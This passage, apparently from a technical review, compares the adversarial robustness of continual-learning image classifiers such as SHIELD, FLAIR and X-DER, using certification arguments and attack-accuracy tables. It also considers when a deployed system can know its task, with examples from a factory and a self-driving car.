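To certify the final answer, one would also have to prove that the right network has the lowest entropy for every image in the box. In the example, the cat network's lowest score is $4(0.5-\varepsilon)$ and the ship network's highest is $6(0.2+\varepsilon)$. The cat network is certain to stay more confident only if

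$$4(0.5-\varepsilon)>6(0.2+\varepsilon),$$

which means a radius below 0.08. On its own, the cat network's answer is safe up to a radius of 0.5.

Interval bounds could produce certificates of this kind for SHIELD. The bounds on a network's logits limit how high or low its entropy can go. If the highest possible entropy of the right network were below the lowest possible entropy of every other network, no attack within the bounded range could change which network is chosen. With ten tasks, this would take bounds for ten networks, and a single loose bound could prevent a certificate. Certified accuracy also couldn't exceed clean accuracy, which is 23.11% on Split CIFAR-100. Krukowski and colleagues report only attack scores for the class-incremental setting, so its certified accuracy is unknown.

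### Class-incremental methods with one output layer

FLAIR and most replay methods avoid the choice between networks by using one classifier with an output for every class, so an attack on that classifier targets the whole decision. Cho and colleagues tested several such methods, all with adversarial training, on the same kind of Split CIFAR-100 sequence that Krukowski and colleagues used. The table assumes that SHIELD and HNET were attacked with AutoAttack at the same radius as in SHIELD's main experiments.

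| Method | Stored images | AutoAttack radius | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HNET | None | 2/255 | 21.15% | 10.57% |
| SHIELD | None | 2/255 | 23.11% | 15.17% |
| LwF, multi-class version | None | 8/255 | 27.16% | 6.54% |
| FLAIR | None | 8/255 | 28.72% | 8.59% |
| FLAIR+ | None | 8/255 | 29.47% | 10.20% |
| Plain replay | 2,000 | 8/255 | 18.09% | 6.82% |
| TABA, reproduced | 2,000 | 8/255 | 28.44% | 7.16% |
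| iCaRL | 2,000 | 8/255 | 36.47% | 8.20% |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 8/255 | 38.66% | 13.45% |
| FLAIR+ | 2,000 | 8/255 | 38.04% | 14.43% |

SHIELD has the highest AutoAttack score, but the other methods (apart from HNET) were tested at a radius four times as large. If the accuracy of FLAIR without stored images fell linearly with the radius, it would be about 24% at 2/255, well above SHIELD's 15.17%. This is only a rough estimate, because real curves are rarely straight.

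The methods are hard to rank because they differ in more than the radius. Cho and colleagues used ResNet-18, while SHIELD generates a small version of AlexNet, an older image classifier, and this could explain some of the difference in clean accuracy. AutoAttack may not have targeted SHIELD's choice of task, whereas it attacked the complete decision in FLAIR. The methods with a buffer could also train on old images. A fair comparison would use the same network and radius for every method and attack SHIELD's choice of task directly.

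Results with a known task can't replace the missing results, because the ranking of methods can reverse when the task is unknown. Mi and colleagues combined adversarial training with plain replay and with X-DER, a replay method that limits how much new images can lower the scores of old classes. The table shows accuracy under PGD attack on Split CIFAR-10.

| Stored images | Method | Task known | Task unknown |
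|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Plain replay | 44.30% | 17.86% |
| | X-DER | 60.83% | 16.82% |
| 5,120 | Plain replay | 56.59% | 27.28% |
| | X-DER | 64.11% | 19.24% |

X-DER is clearly better when the model is given the task number and worse when it isn't. It is better at separating the two classes within each task, but this advantage doesn't carry over to separating classes from different tasks. Forgetting explains only part of the drop in scores without the task number. Even a network trained on all five tasks together lost about 24 points under PGD, because the attacker had nine wrong answers to aim for instead of one.

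A single classifier can also be vulnerable to an attacker who doesn't have its current weights. *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning* (2025) tested TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split CIFAR-100 against attacks computed on the model from another stage of training. FGSM attacks computed on the stage-nine model succeeded nearly 50% of the time. A developer who releases a new model after each task may therefore help attackers even if the latest weights stay secret.

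### When the system really does know the task

Some systems don't need to infer the task number. Suppose a factory makes ten products and uses a camera to look for defects in each. The production schedule shows which product is on the line, so the system can load the matching network. Inferring the product from the picture would add errors and give attackers another target. For this factory, the task-incremental results are the relevant ones, and a certificate for the current product's network covers the final answer.

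The factory then has to protect the task number too. Anyone who can alter the schedule can make the system use the wrong network without changing any images. The number should come from a source that is out of reach of an attacker who can change the images.

Benchmarks differ in how plausible it is that a system would be given the task number. In Rotated MNIST, a sensor could measure the camera's angle. In Split CIFAR-100, the classes are grouped at random, so the task number narrows the picture to one of ten unrelated things. It is hard to think of a source that could supply this number without first recognising most of what is in the picture.

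Whether a self-driving car can identify the task depends on how the tasks are divided. If each task covers the road signs of one country, the car can usually choose the network from its location. If the first task covers speed limits and the second covers warning signs, the car can't determine in advance which kind of sign comes next. It would need a single classifier for all the signs, or a network-selection method that has itself withstood attacks.
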